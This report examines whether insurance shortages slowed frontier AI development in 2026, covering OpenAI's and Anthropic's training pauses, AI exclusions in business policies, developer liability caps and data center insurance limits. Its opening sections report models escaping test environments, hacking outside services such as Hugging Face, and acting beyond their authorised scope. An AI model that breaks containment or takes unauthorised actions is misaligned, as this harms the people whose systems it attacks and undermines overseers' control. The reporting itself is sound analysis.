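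### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could safely restart.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

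OpenAI disclosed another halt on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, so OpenAI had not stopped developing AI.

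OpenAI said it needed the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI said these measures came with "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

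A company rarely spends that much purely for show, but safety was not its only possible motive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives a company a reason to avoid another embarrassing incident, but also a reason not to fall behind its rival, which weighs against a pause.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. This pause was wider, covering reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models.

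OpenAI resumed frontier model training on October 1, 11 days after pausing it in September, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

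Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account that the problems behind the pause are fixed. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI explained its reasons at length in its August post but did not mention insurers, premiums or liability. Insurance does not come up in the Straits Times and Business Standard reports of the October restart either.

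### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished or nearly finished model, but it is also the least well documented. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

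OpenAI may have lost only one version through this decision. By late October thezvi was already looking ahead to a 6.2 Astra. Still, a lack of insurance might plausibly influence this kind of decision, since OpenAI could have sold the model and chose not to.

The reported reason doesn't settle whether insurance played a part. As the previous section described, some AI policies cover a model only when a customer uses it for its declared purpose. An insurer asked to cover GPT-6.1 Astra would have worried about the same behaviour that worried OpenAI's safety staff. If an insurer had refused and OpenAI had dropped the release as a result, the company could truthfully have given the same explanation.

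There is no sign that a lack of insurance halted AI training or releases in 2026. The safety problem is also enough to explain the decision to halt, because a customer who buys a model to do one job does not want it doing others.

### Anthropic's halted tests and training

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, covers both disclosures.

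After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own, according to Reuters. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused.

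Anthropic attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two faults in the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company moved 150 product engineers, who would otherwise have been building things to sell, to work mainly on security.

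Halting an evaluation is weak evidence of caution about releasing a model, because it may delay the release but also leaves the model less thoroughly tested in the meantime. Pausing the training environments is closer to restraint, because a model that practises less on risky tasks may become less capable at them.

Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had paused some of its riskier training, but it had probably done so by August 14. On that day, it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and Axios therefore presented OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging. A halt over insurance could go unannounced for just as long, or never be announced.

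### The rules for releasing a model

OpenAI's main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, sort models by dangerous capability. The August measures followed because Astra might belong at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company described planned additions on monitoring, alignment and security, but did not propose any requirement to hold insurance or to show that it could pay for a disaster.

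Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. So Anthropic openly considers its rivals' position when deciding whether to pause. If insurance also affected those decisions, it would be a little odd for the company to publicise one commercial consideration and hide the other.

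Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it might delay, restrict or abandon a release if evaluations or monitoring showed that more testing was needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) also covers the filing's warning about insurance, but gives testing as the only reason to hold a model back.

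That is better evidence than an omission from a blog post. A company that made insurance a condition of releasing its main products would have good reason to warn investors, because insurers could then interrupt its revenue by declining to renew. Anthropic's lawyers were plainly willing to list unlikely risks. Insurance may still affect release decisions informally, through conversations between executives that aren't reflected in any written policy.

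Anthropic's legislative proposals do not make insurance a condition either, at least as the press has described them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, in October the company was privately promoting a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of severe harm. The threshold was more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

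This test depends on the size of the harm, regardless of who pays for it. A model that could cause $900 million of damage and no injuries would fall below the threshold, even though $900 million is three times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's insurance cover. The government could not block the model on that ground, and the developer would have to decide whether to risk a mostly uninsured loss.

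### How much the silence proves

Lawyers writing in National Law Review after the summer's incidents advised companies to treat records of their AI safeguards as exhibits in future trials, because jurors will want to see what a company did before something went wrong. A public post about a pause could become such an exhibit. A juror may admire a company that stopped because its models were dangerous, but one that stopped because nobody would insure it would look as though it would have accepted the danger if someone else had been paying. A competent lawyer would notice this difference before the company published the post.

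So the public statements probably overstate the role of safety and understate that of money. But the timing of the halts, which is harder for lawyers to shape, also suggests that insurance wasn't the cause. Training stopped after security incidents and resumed after security repairs. Nobody has reported that OpenAI or Anthropic lost cover just before a halt or gained any just before a restart. In South Korea in 2012, by contrast, oil imports stopped when insurance disappeared and resumed when Iran offered a replacement.

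The shortage of cover lasted throughout, and timing cannot rule out that it made both companies react more strongly to the incidents than insured companies would have. Suppose that two more weeks of training with weak security carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion claim, and that paying it would cause financial distress costing another $20 billion. An uninsured company that could afford to pay would face an expected cost of $70 million from continuing, so it would pause if a two-week delay cost $30 million.

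If the same company had bought full cover at the start of the year, the premium would already be spent. Two more weeks of danger would add nothing to its expected bill, so it would carry on to save the $30 million. In this example, the company stops because, without insurance, it fears being sued.

An insurer with $50 billion at stake would presumably require secure training environments as a condition of cover, or reserve the right to raise the premium after an incident. If the conditions were strict enough, an insured company would pause too, and the lack of insurance would make no difference. Nobody sells a policy of that size, so its terms are unknown.

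Fear of liability could therefore have contributed to every voluntary halt without anyone mentioning insurance. But a lack of insurance held the work back only if cover would have let it continue. Liability insurance also would not have covered some of what OpenAI stood to lose, such as damage to its own systems.

The potential claims from the incidents also look small compared with the gap in cover. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If 100 organisations each claimed $1 million, the total would be $100 million, a third of the upper figure for OpenAI's policy (if the policy covers such claims at all). The billions of dollars in missing cover would matter only for a much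 worse incident, though the companies may well have had one in mind when they stopped.

### What insurers and insiders have said

No developer, insurer or former employee appears to have said publicly that insurance changed a decision to train or release a frontier model. Insurers would have a commercial reason to advertise such a case, because it would show that their policies make AI safer. Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal that insurance has the "potential" to help police AI through conditions on cover. The article, as reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives no example of a frontier developer changing its plans to meet such conditions.

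Among former employees, Rune Kvist, who left Anthropic and now sells AI insurance, came closest to blaming a lack of insurance for a halt. He said the planned share sales were drawing attention to the "gaps in the insurance and other safety nets". He was describing what investors notice, and did not claim that the gaps had stopped anything at Anthropic.

Insurers responded to the summer's incidents mostly by reviewing their contracts. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among those checking the wording of their cyber policies, according to Reuters, which interviewed eight executives at major companies as well as analysts. They wanted to settle whether an AI agent counts as an attacker, and who is liable when it causes a loss no one intended. Those questions affect the businesses that buy AI models as much as the companies that train them.

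## AI exclusions in business insurance and the demand for AI models

A developer that can operate without insurance could still lose revenue if its customers can't insure their use of its models. A hospital or builder might stop using AI, for example, and the developer might then train fewer models. Insurers spent much of 2026 securing the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, so a lack of insurance could hold back developers indirectly.

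### What the exclusions say

Much of the wording of AI exclusions comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, which writes standard forms that insurers attach to their policies. Roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits a "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation.

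Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes each form. CG 40 47 removes all three kinds of loss when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. (The third form, CG 35 08, removes injury and property damage from separate cover for products and finished work.)

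If a garden centre's website chatbot falsely tells customers that a rival sells diseased plants, and the rival sues, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would let the garden centre's insurer refuse to pay. If the chatbot recommends mixing two weedkillers and a customer ends up in hospital, only CG 40 47 would let the insurer refuse.

The words "arising out of" could make the exclusion very broad. According to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, if a builder used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job, a later claim on the project might fall within CG 40 47.

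The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion. It applies to D&O insurance, errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and fiduciary liability insurance. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the wording, which excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which, read literally, includes spam filters.

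CSIS points out that the word "alleged" means a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentions AI in a complaint. The exclusion also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so a company could lose cover because of somebody else's software.

Courts may not apply AI exclusions as broadly as insurers want. Policyholder Pulse, a law blog for companies that buy insurance, notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. They also generally make an insurer defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it, and they often reject readings of an exclusion that would leave the policy with little or no cover. These are arguments a policyholder's lawyer would make, and no leading case has tested them on AI yet.

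### Filing an exclusion and applying it

Insurers don't have to use the new forms they file with state regulators. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Under "file-and-use" laws, an insurer can treat a form as approved if the regulator does not reject it in time. Underwriters can then attach it to some customers' policies but not others.

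| What the figure counts | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by large insurers to exclude AI that states approved | More than 80% | Reported April 23, 2026 | The Information, cited by CSIS |
| Filings that states approved or rejected outright | Over 41% approved, under 1% rejected | January 1 to April 21, 2026 | Insuraviews, cited by Big I |
| Insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions | More than 60 | 2026 | CSIS |
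| State-level records of generative AI exclusions | 4,078, of which 2,369 in force | To July 31, 2026 | Trades Coverage, cited by Rosanes |

The two approval rates conflict less than they seem to. More than half of the insurance filings that Insuraviews tracked had been neither approved nor rejected, presumably because states were still reviewing them. Regulators approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. The Information may have counted mostly decided requests, or a different group of insurers. In the few rejections, regulators cited overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

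The 4,078 records make the movement look bigger than it is, because an insurer that files one form in 49 states creates 49 records. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings that Insuraviews studied. "In force" presumably means that the insurer may now use the form, because a state filing doesn't show which customers have it on their policies. Bloomberg Law reports that 2,369 exclusions were filed, all for general liability. Rosanes reports 2,369 as the number in force across several kinds of policy, which fits better with the larger total.

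Nobody appears to have published a count of policies with an AI exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but he sells the cover that customers would then need. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies. At about the same time, the insurance lawyers in Bloomberg Law wrote of the "limited rollout of AI exclusions to date". The lawyers' description seems safer, since the evidence for rapid spread is mostly filings.

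An insurer may file an AI exclusion without planning to use it. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase, but also that it had no current plans to use the exclusion. In October an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times reprinted, that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically and that this is "common practice across the industry". If so, some of the 60 groups may have filed out of routine rather than fear of AI, though all of them can still use the forms.

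Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to discourage insurers from excluding AI. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. He said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, but conceded that AI agents create some new risks that the industry needs to manage together. The same month, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle said that there had been very few claims so far, and Studer argued that it will soon be impossible to separate AI from the causes of ordinary losses (Saini 2026).

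Marsh isn't neutral, because brokers benefit when the policies they arrange are worth buying. But its threat gives insurers a commercial reason not to exclude AI, since the first to do so may lose customers to a rival that still covers it. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that some insurers might see an opportunity to charge extra for covering AI, but she expected most kinds of policy to include some form of AI exclusion soon.

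### How much AI risk sits in silent cover

In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither name AI nor exclude it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The Journal attributed the same share to Aon, but for insured AI risks in general. Three of the paper's authors work at Aon, so both figures may come from a single estimate. That estimate is probably rough, since many insurers, according to the paper, don't ask their customers about AI and so don't know how exposed they are.

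Silent cover, from traditional policies with broad promises and no AI exclusion, may protect customers against new AI risks better than some specialist policies do, according to lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law. D&O or cyber insurance may pay for claims that a company exaggerated its AI, and cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure disrupts a supply chain, according to Jones Day's *aeye on coverage maximizing insurance for ai risks amid emerging exclusions* (2026). According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover, though they were a poor fit from the start for claims over a model's output or decisions.

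A customer with silent cover learns only after a loss whether it applies. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that negligent design had made its social media addictive. People who sue over chatbots may well frame their claims similarly.

CSIS uses a table from the Geneva Association to argue that cover for AI risks has already largely disappeared. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and lists 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count is a poor measure of the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk. If each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still count as excluded, but the company would have no gap. More worryingly, the table shows that some AI risks aren't covered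 by any of the eight kinds of policy.

### The argument that uninsured means prohibited

In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen starts from silent cover. Most business policies predate the generative AI boom and so are generally agreed to cover the technology. Insurers now have permission to remove that cover and could do so when the policies are next renewed. A company that uses AI would then face large lawsuits without insurance, and might lose protection it already has. Many companies would treat this as nearly a legal ban, so AI adoption would slow. In the worst case, Allen writes, the AI revolution could come to a "screeching halt".

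The paper recommends licensed bodies to verify AI systems, and Allen had funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed that idea. The funding is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

The point about losing existing protection is stronger than it first appears, because an AI exclusion could leave a business uninsured for ordinary accidents as well as for the AI's mistakes. Suppose a wall collapses and injures someone, and the builder's ordinary policy would pay the $1 million claim. If the builder had used AI to estimate the materials, the insurer could argue that the claim arose out of AI and refuse to pay.

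Berkley's broader wording weakens the deterrent to using AI. If an allegation of AI use by anybody is enough to trigger the exclusion, a company can't restore its cover by avoiding AI.

The last step of Allen's argument, that a lack of insurance effectively prohibits an activity, is the weakest. The oil tankers in his opening example from 2012 had no acceptable insurance at all, whereas a builder with an AI exclusion still has a general liability policy. Proof of insurance is usually a short certificate that shows the policy and its limit but rarely lists every exclusion, so most clients would let the builder start work. The exclusion changes the builder's behaviour only if the builder knows about it, and Lucas reports that most businesses haven't checked their cover.

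Among companies that do know, the effect should depend on size. Suppose AI would save a builder $12,000 a year but add a 1-in-500 chance each year of a $5 million claim that no insurer will pay.

- A builder with $500,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the expected cost is $1,000 a year, and using AI looks worthwhile.
- A builder with $20 million could pay, but suppose the upheaval would cost another $2 million. The expected cost is then $14,000, and the builder does without AI.
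- A builder with $10 billion could pay without any upheaval. The expected cost is $10,000, so this builder uses AI as well.

In this example, only the middle-sized company holds back. Real owners of small firms may fear losing the business far more than the $1,000 figure implies, so some of them would hold back too. But the example doesn't support the claim that most companies would.

Allen's own evidence on large companies also counts against his argument. He reports that they routinely accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because the alternative is to go without frontier AI, so they are knowingly going ahead with poor protection. A large company can also cover the gap through a captive insurer, which Fenwick suggests for AI risks that other insurers exclude.

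Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expected a specialist market to develop as one had for cyber risk. Allen answers that such a market could take decades to develop without better data and outside checks on AI systems.

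Some insurers already cover AI risks. Standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS. A $2 million limit may be enough for a garden centre but far too low for a hospital chain. Armilla, which sells through Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million for losses such as those from a model's false answers or poor performance. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

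The cover is also patchy. AXA XL's cyber policy extension protects companies that develop or run their own generative AI, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, describes a market split over AI with no clear standard, and reports that contractors have no replacement policy from an "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer. By contrast, standalone cyber policies were already on sale when ISO removed cyber losses from general liability insurance.

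### What the developers promise their customers

Contracts with AI developers usually prevent businesses from recovering losses caused by a model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set the same limit, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. All four also refuse to pay for consequential damages (knock-on losses such as lost profits), and their standard terms don't guarantee how well a model will perform.

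Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $2 million a year for a model. The model gives bad advice on doses, and the group owes the harmed patients $30 million. It could recover at most $2 million from the developer. If its business insurance excluded AI, it would have to pay $3 million itself with a $25 million specialist policy, or $28 million without one.

The main exception to the caps is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect customers against claims that the AI infringed somebody's rights. CSIS notes that these promises don't cover deaths, discrimination, defamation or cyberattacks.

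The caps leave most of the newly uninsured risk with customers, so exclusions in customers' policies affect a developer mainly through its sales. An injured person who never signed the contract can still sue the developer directly, as the families in the chatbot cases have done. If sales suffered, the developer could raise the caps to keep customers buying, but this would add to its own uninsured liabilities. Developers' promises on intellectual property suggest that they will accept some extra liability when customers are nervous enough.

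There is little evidence that developers need to make such an offer. Large customers complain about the terms but accept them, and with so few frontier developers to choose from, small customers have even less power to negotiate.

### Smaller AI suppliers

Many businesses buy AI products from smaller software companies that build on frontier models. These suppliers are more vulnerable to AI exclusions than the frontier developers are, because customers routinely ask suppliers for proof of insurance. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law advise companies to consider including insurance requirements in their contracts with AI vendors.

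Technology E&O is the most important policy for a software supplier. If its insurer added an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, the supplier would lose cover for the product it sells. According to Policyholder Pulse, a court might refuse to enforce the exclusion in that situation because it would defeat the purpose of the policy, but that possibility is little help to a supplier that must show a customer proof of insurance right away.

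Specialist insurers don't always fill that gap. Testudo planned to exclude companies that develop or sell AI products, on the grounds that their technology E&O insurance already covered them. A supplier whose E&O insurer then excluded AI would have no AI coverage from either insurer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures some suppliers for up to $50 million each. It requires them to meet its own safety standard for AI agents and undergo outside tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Other suppliers may find the tests too expensive.

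Neither CSIS nor Trout and colleagues name a supplier that lost a sale for lack of AI insurance. This has probably happened somewhere, but the developer of the underlying model may not have lost revenue as a result. The customer might choose a bigger supplier that uses the same model, or buy directly from the developer. OpenAI's revenue could even rise if the customer switched from a small company using a rival's model to ChatGPT. Exclusions might well concentrate AI sales among fewer companies without reducing the total amount of AI that businesses buy.

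### Adoption, revenue and the growth nobody can see

Surveys are the most direct way to find out whether companies avoid AI because they can't insure it. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI "due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". Insurance would pay for such failures without preventing them. It might have reassured some of these leaders, but the survey result doesn't show that.

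The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make decisions about corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Trout and colleagues call it "no coincidence" that so many leaders want cover when so many have slowed down. But people whose job is buying insurance may want it more than their employers do, and a company that wants a policy may still proceed without one. There seems to be no published survey in which companies name a lack of insurance as their reason for not using AI, perhaps because nobody has asked them.

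Adoption has meanwhile grown quickly. The consultancy Bain estimates that 95% of American companies use generative AI, according to Big I, though a share that high presumably includes companies where only a few employees use a chatbot. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. But ISO's exclusions took effect only in January 2026, so the 2025 figure can't show how customers respond to them.

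Figures for 2026 are a little more useful. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year was more than thirteen times its revenue in the same period of 2025. Contractors offer a closer test, because insurers in nearly every state have filed AI exclusions for the policies contractors commonly buy. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025, according to Rosanes. The exclusions clearly haven't stopped contractors from using AI. But few contractors seem to know about the exclusions, and many may not have one yet, so the survey can't show what they would do if they found out.

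Sales that grew fast could also have grown faster without exclusions. If exclusions had reduced Anthropic's sales by 5%, its revenue for the nine months would otherwise have been about $34.9 billion instead of $33.2 billion, and it would have grown about fourteenfold instead of thirteenfold. Nobody could detect that difference from total revenue alone. The missing $1.7 billion would be only about 2% of what Anthropic's share offering raised in November, so it would be unlikely to stop the company from training a model. A 30% loss of sales would be about $14 billion over the same period, which would matter much more to a company with nearly $70 billion of computing and other commitments due within a year.

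The one published estimate of the economic cost of an insurance shortage is weak. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company calculates that a shortage could cost the United States some $200 billion of GDP over a decade. It started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise American GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years, or nearly $2 trillion on the company's assumptions. It then lowered the country's score on an index of how well prepared its institutions are for AI and reduced the gain in proportion, by about a tenth. The calculation uses no evidence of how companies behave when they lose insurance. The company sells AI insurance, and several of its employees helped write the paper that gives the estimate.

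Policy renewals may provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how AI spending changed at similar companies whose insurers did and didn't add an exclusion. They could look in Minnesota, where Trades Coverage found no generative AI exclusion filings, though insurers that don't need state approval for their forms may still use exclusions there. If Allen is right, Wisconsin contractors who learn of an exclusion should cut back on AI, while similar contractors in Minnesota don't.

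## Insurance for AI data centers

Companies that build AI data centers need property and construction insurance, which covers damage to the buildings and equipment from events such as fires and tornadoes. It doesn't cover liability for what a model does. Lenders commonly require this insurance in their loan contracts, so if insurers can't supply enough, a bank can refuse to lend. That could stop construction and keep frontier developers from getting the computing they need to train and run their models.

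### What the policies pay for

During construction, the main policy is builders' risk insurance, which pays for damage to an unfinished building. Delay-in-startup cover pays for the income an owner loses when such damage delays the opening. According to *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, most builders' risk policies cover only the basic structure and end when the building is substantially complete. Owners and tenants insure the chips and the working data center under separate property policies, usually with business interruption cover for income lost in a shutdown.

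Large campuses open in phases, so halls full of working chips can stand next to a building site. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that a construction accident could damage a working hall and lead to a complicated claim under several policies.

Lost income is harder to insure than the buildings. Sedat Kunt, who leads the builders' risk practice at Marsh, told ENR that the rent lost on a large campus can almost equal the cost of building it. Even a small fire could cause a long shutdown, because high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can take years to arrive in the United States, according to Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026). Kunt said Marsh could arrange $8 billion or $9 billion of cover for a project, but less if the client also wants delay-in-startup insurance.

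### Why one site can be too big to insure

According to Kunt, a big data center project cost perhaps $1 billion to $2.5 billion two years ago and now costs $5 billion to $25 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* reports that some large insurers will cover a "low single-digit" number of billions of dollars at one site. Insurers were used to sharing the cover for big projects, such as the largest bridges and tunnels, which can need $5 billion to $10 billion, but not for projects of this size.

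Adding more insurers has limited benefit because they are all exposed to the same places. Texas and Virginia have more than 40% of American data center capacity, counting planned sites, and companies are building many sites within 10 or 20 miles of each other. About 40% of the country's capacity is in tornado-prone areas. One storm could damage several sites that the same insurers cover.

The same insurers can also be exposed several times at one site, because the company that builds a campus and the technology company that rents it may each buy insurance there. St. Clair said the combined values at one campus can easily exceed $50 billion. According to ENR, Swiss Re has estimated that a natural catastrophe could cause close to $10 billion of losses at a single site. That would equal about 9% of all insured catastrophe losses worldwide in 2025.

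### The cover available for two Meta sites

Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will cost more than $10 billion, and its Hyperion campus in Louisiana more than $50 billion. Meta doesn't appear to have published how much insurance it has for either, but the coverage limits available give a rough idea of the most it could have bought.

Marsh's policies for the biggest data centers usually have limits of $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, and Kunt knew of only three placements in the industry above $5 billion. The largest packages cover about $8.5 billion, on projects worth up to $25 billion, according to The Economist, as cited by the Swedish business site Realtid (*Datacenter blir allt mer avancerade*).

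| Cover | Share of a $10 billion site | Share of a $50 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion (where Marsh starts for a $10 billion project) | 25% | 5% |
| $5 billion (the limit of Aon's pooled program since July 2026) | 50% | 10% |
| $8.5 billion (the largest packages) | 85% | 17% |

Estimates of the industry-wide insurance gap differ, partly because one was misreported. Patricia Kwan of S&P told ENR that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a large campus's value, which leaves at least half uninsured. ENR's summary reversed this, giving the uninsured share as one-third to half. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, also put the uninsured share at "up to half". Kwan's own words are the better guide to the size of the gap.

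Some of that gap exists because buyers choose not to insure fully. Technology companies can find full cover too expensive and carry much of the risk themselves, according to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers*. Karen Clark, who runs a risk-modelling firm, told the Journal that premiums become "quite large, very quickly". A company as rich as Meta may reasonably decide to pay for tornado damage itself instead of buying the policy. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap comes from buyers declining cover and how much from insurers refusing it.

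### What lenders want, and what they accept

Business Recorder's *Demand and risks for global data centre insurance growing* reports that lenders have been pressing insurers for limits that cover the full cost of construction, and ENR reports that insurers can't meet that demand at a workable price. *The big deal about data centers*, written by Blum and Lederer for Moody's, describes insurance as a gatekeeper for capital. These accounts come from insurers, brokers and analysts. The loan agreements are mostly private, so it is hard to know how much cover they require or how often lenders waive the requirement.

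A lender doesn't need full insurance cover to be fairly safe. Suppose a bank lends $14 billion against a $20 billion campus that has $3.5 billion of insurance, and a tornado destroys half of it. If the surviving half keeps its value of $10 billion, the bank can recover $13.5 billion, including the insurance money, and loses $0.5 billion. If it had lent $13 billion, it would have lost nothing. So a bank worried about insurance can lend less, and the owner has to put in more of its own money.

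According to *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers* (Wells, 2026), S&P has warned that the insurance gap could act as a "capital-structure constraint", meaning a limit on how much of a project borrowed money can fund.

A guarantee from a rich company also protects the bank. Recent data center financings have relied on guarantees and other contract terms to cover losses above the insured limits, according to Swiss Re Institute, and in some cases the guarantors were Meta, Google and Nvidia. If the tornado in the example destroyed the whole campus, insurance would pay $3.5 billion of the $14 billion loan and the guarantor would owe the other $10.5 billion. Meta could pay that, but a small data center company without a rich tenant to guarantee its loan could not, so a shortage of insurance should stop small builders first.

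### How insurers and brokers responded

Insurers used to cover large construction projects for their full replacement cost, but Kunt told ENR that now "you can't really buy $20 billion insurance on a $20 billion project." Insurers instead set the limit by the probable maximum loss, an engineering estimate of the largest loss likely from a fire or a storm. As Wells explains, this estimate assumes that some of the safety measures fail. A harsher estimate, the maximum foreseeable loss, assumes that all of them fail.

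Suppose a campus has ten buildings worth $2 billion each, set well apart. Engineers might expect a fire to destroy one building and a tornado to destroy two. A $4 billion policy would cover either loss in full, and insuring the other $16 billion would help only if a single event destroyed three or more buildings. The uninsured share of a site's value therefore overstates the insurance gap.

Swiss Re Institute notes that insurers have long covered petrochemical plants, power stations and offshore energy in this way, and urges lenders to accept it for data centers. Swiss Re would gain if they did. The estimate is the weak point because no data center of this size has yet had a major loss. "You're betting on the probability," Clark told the Journal, and she said developers can't protect a site from the most severe tornadoes.

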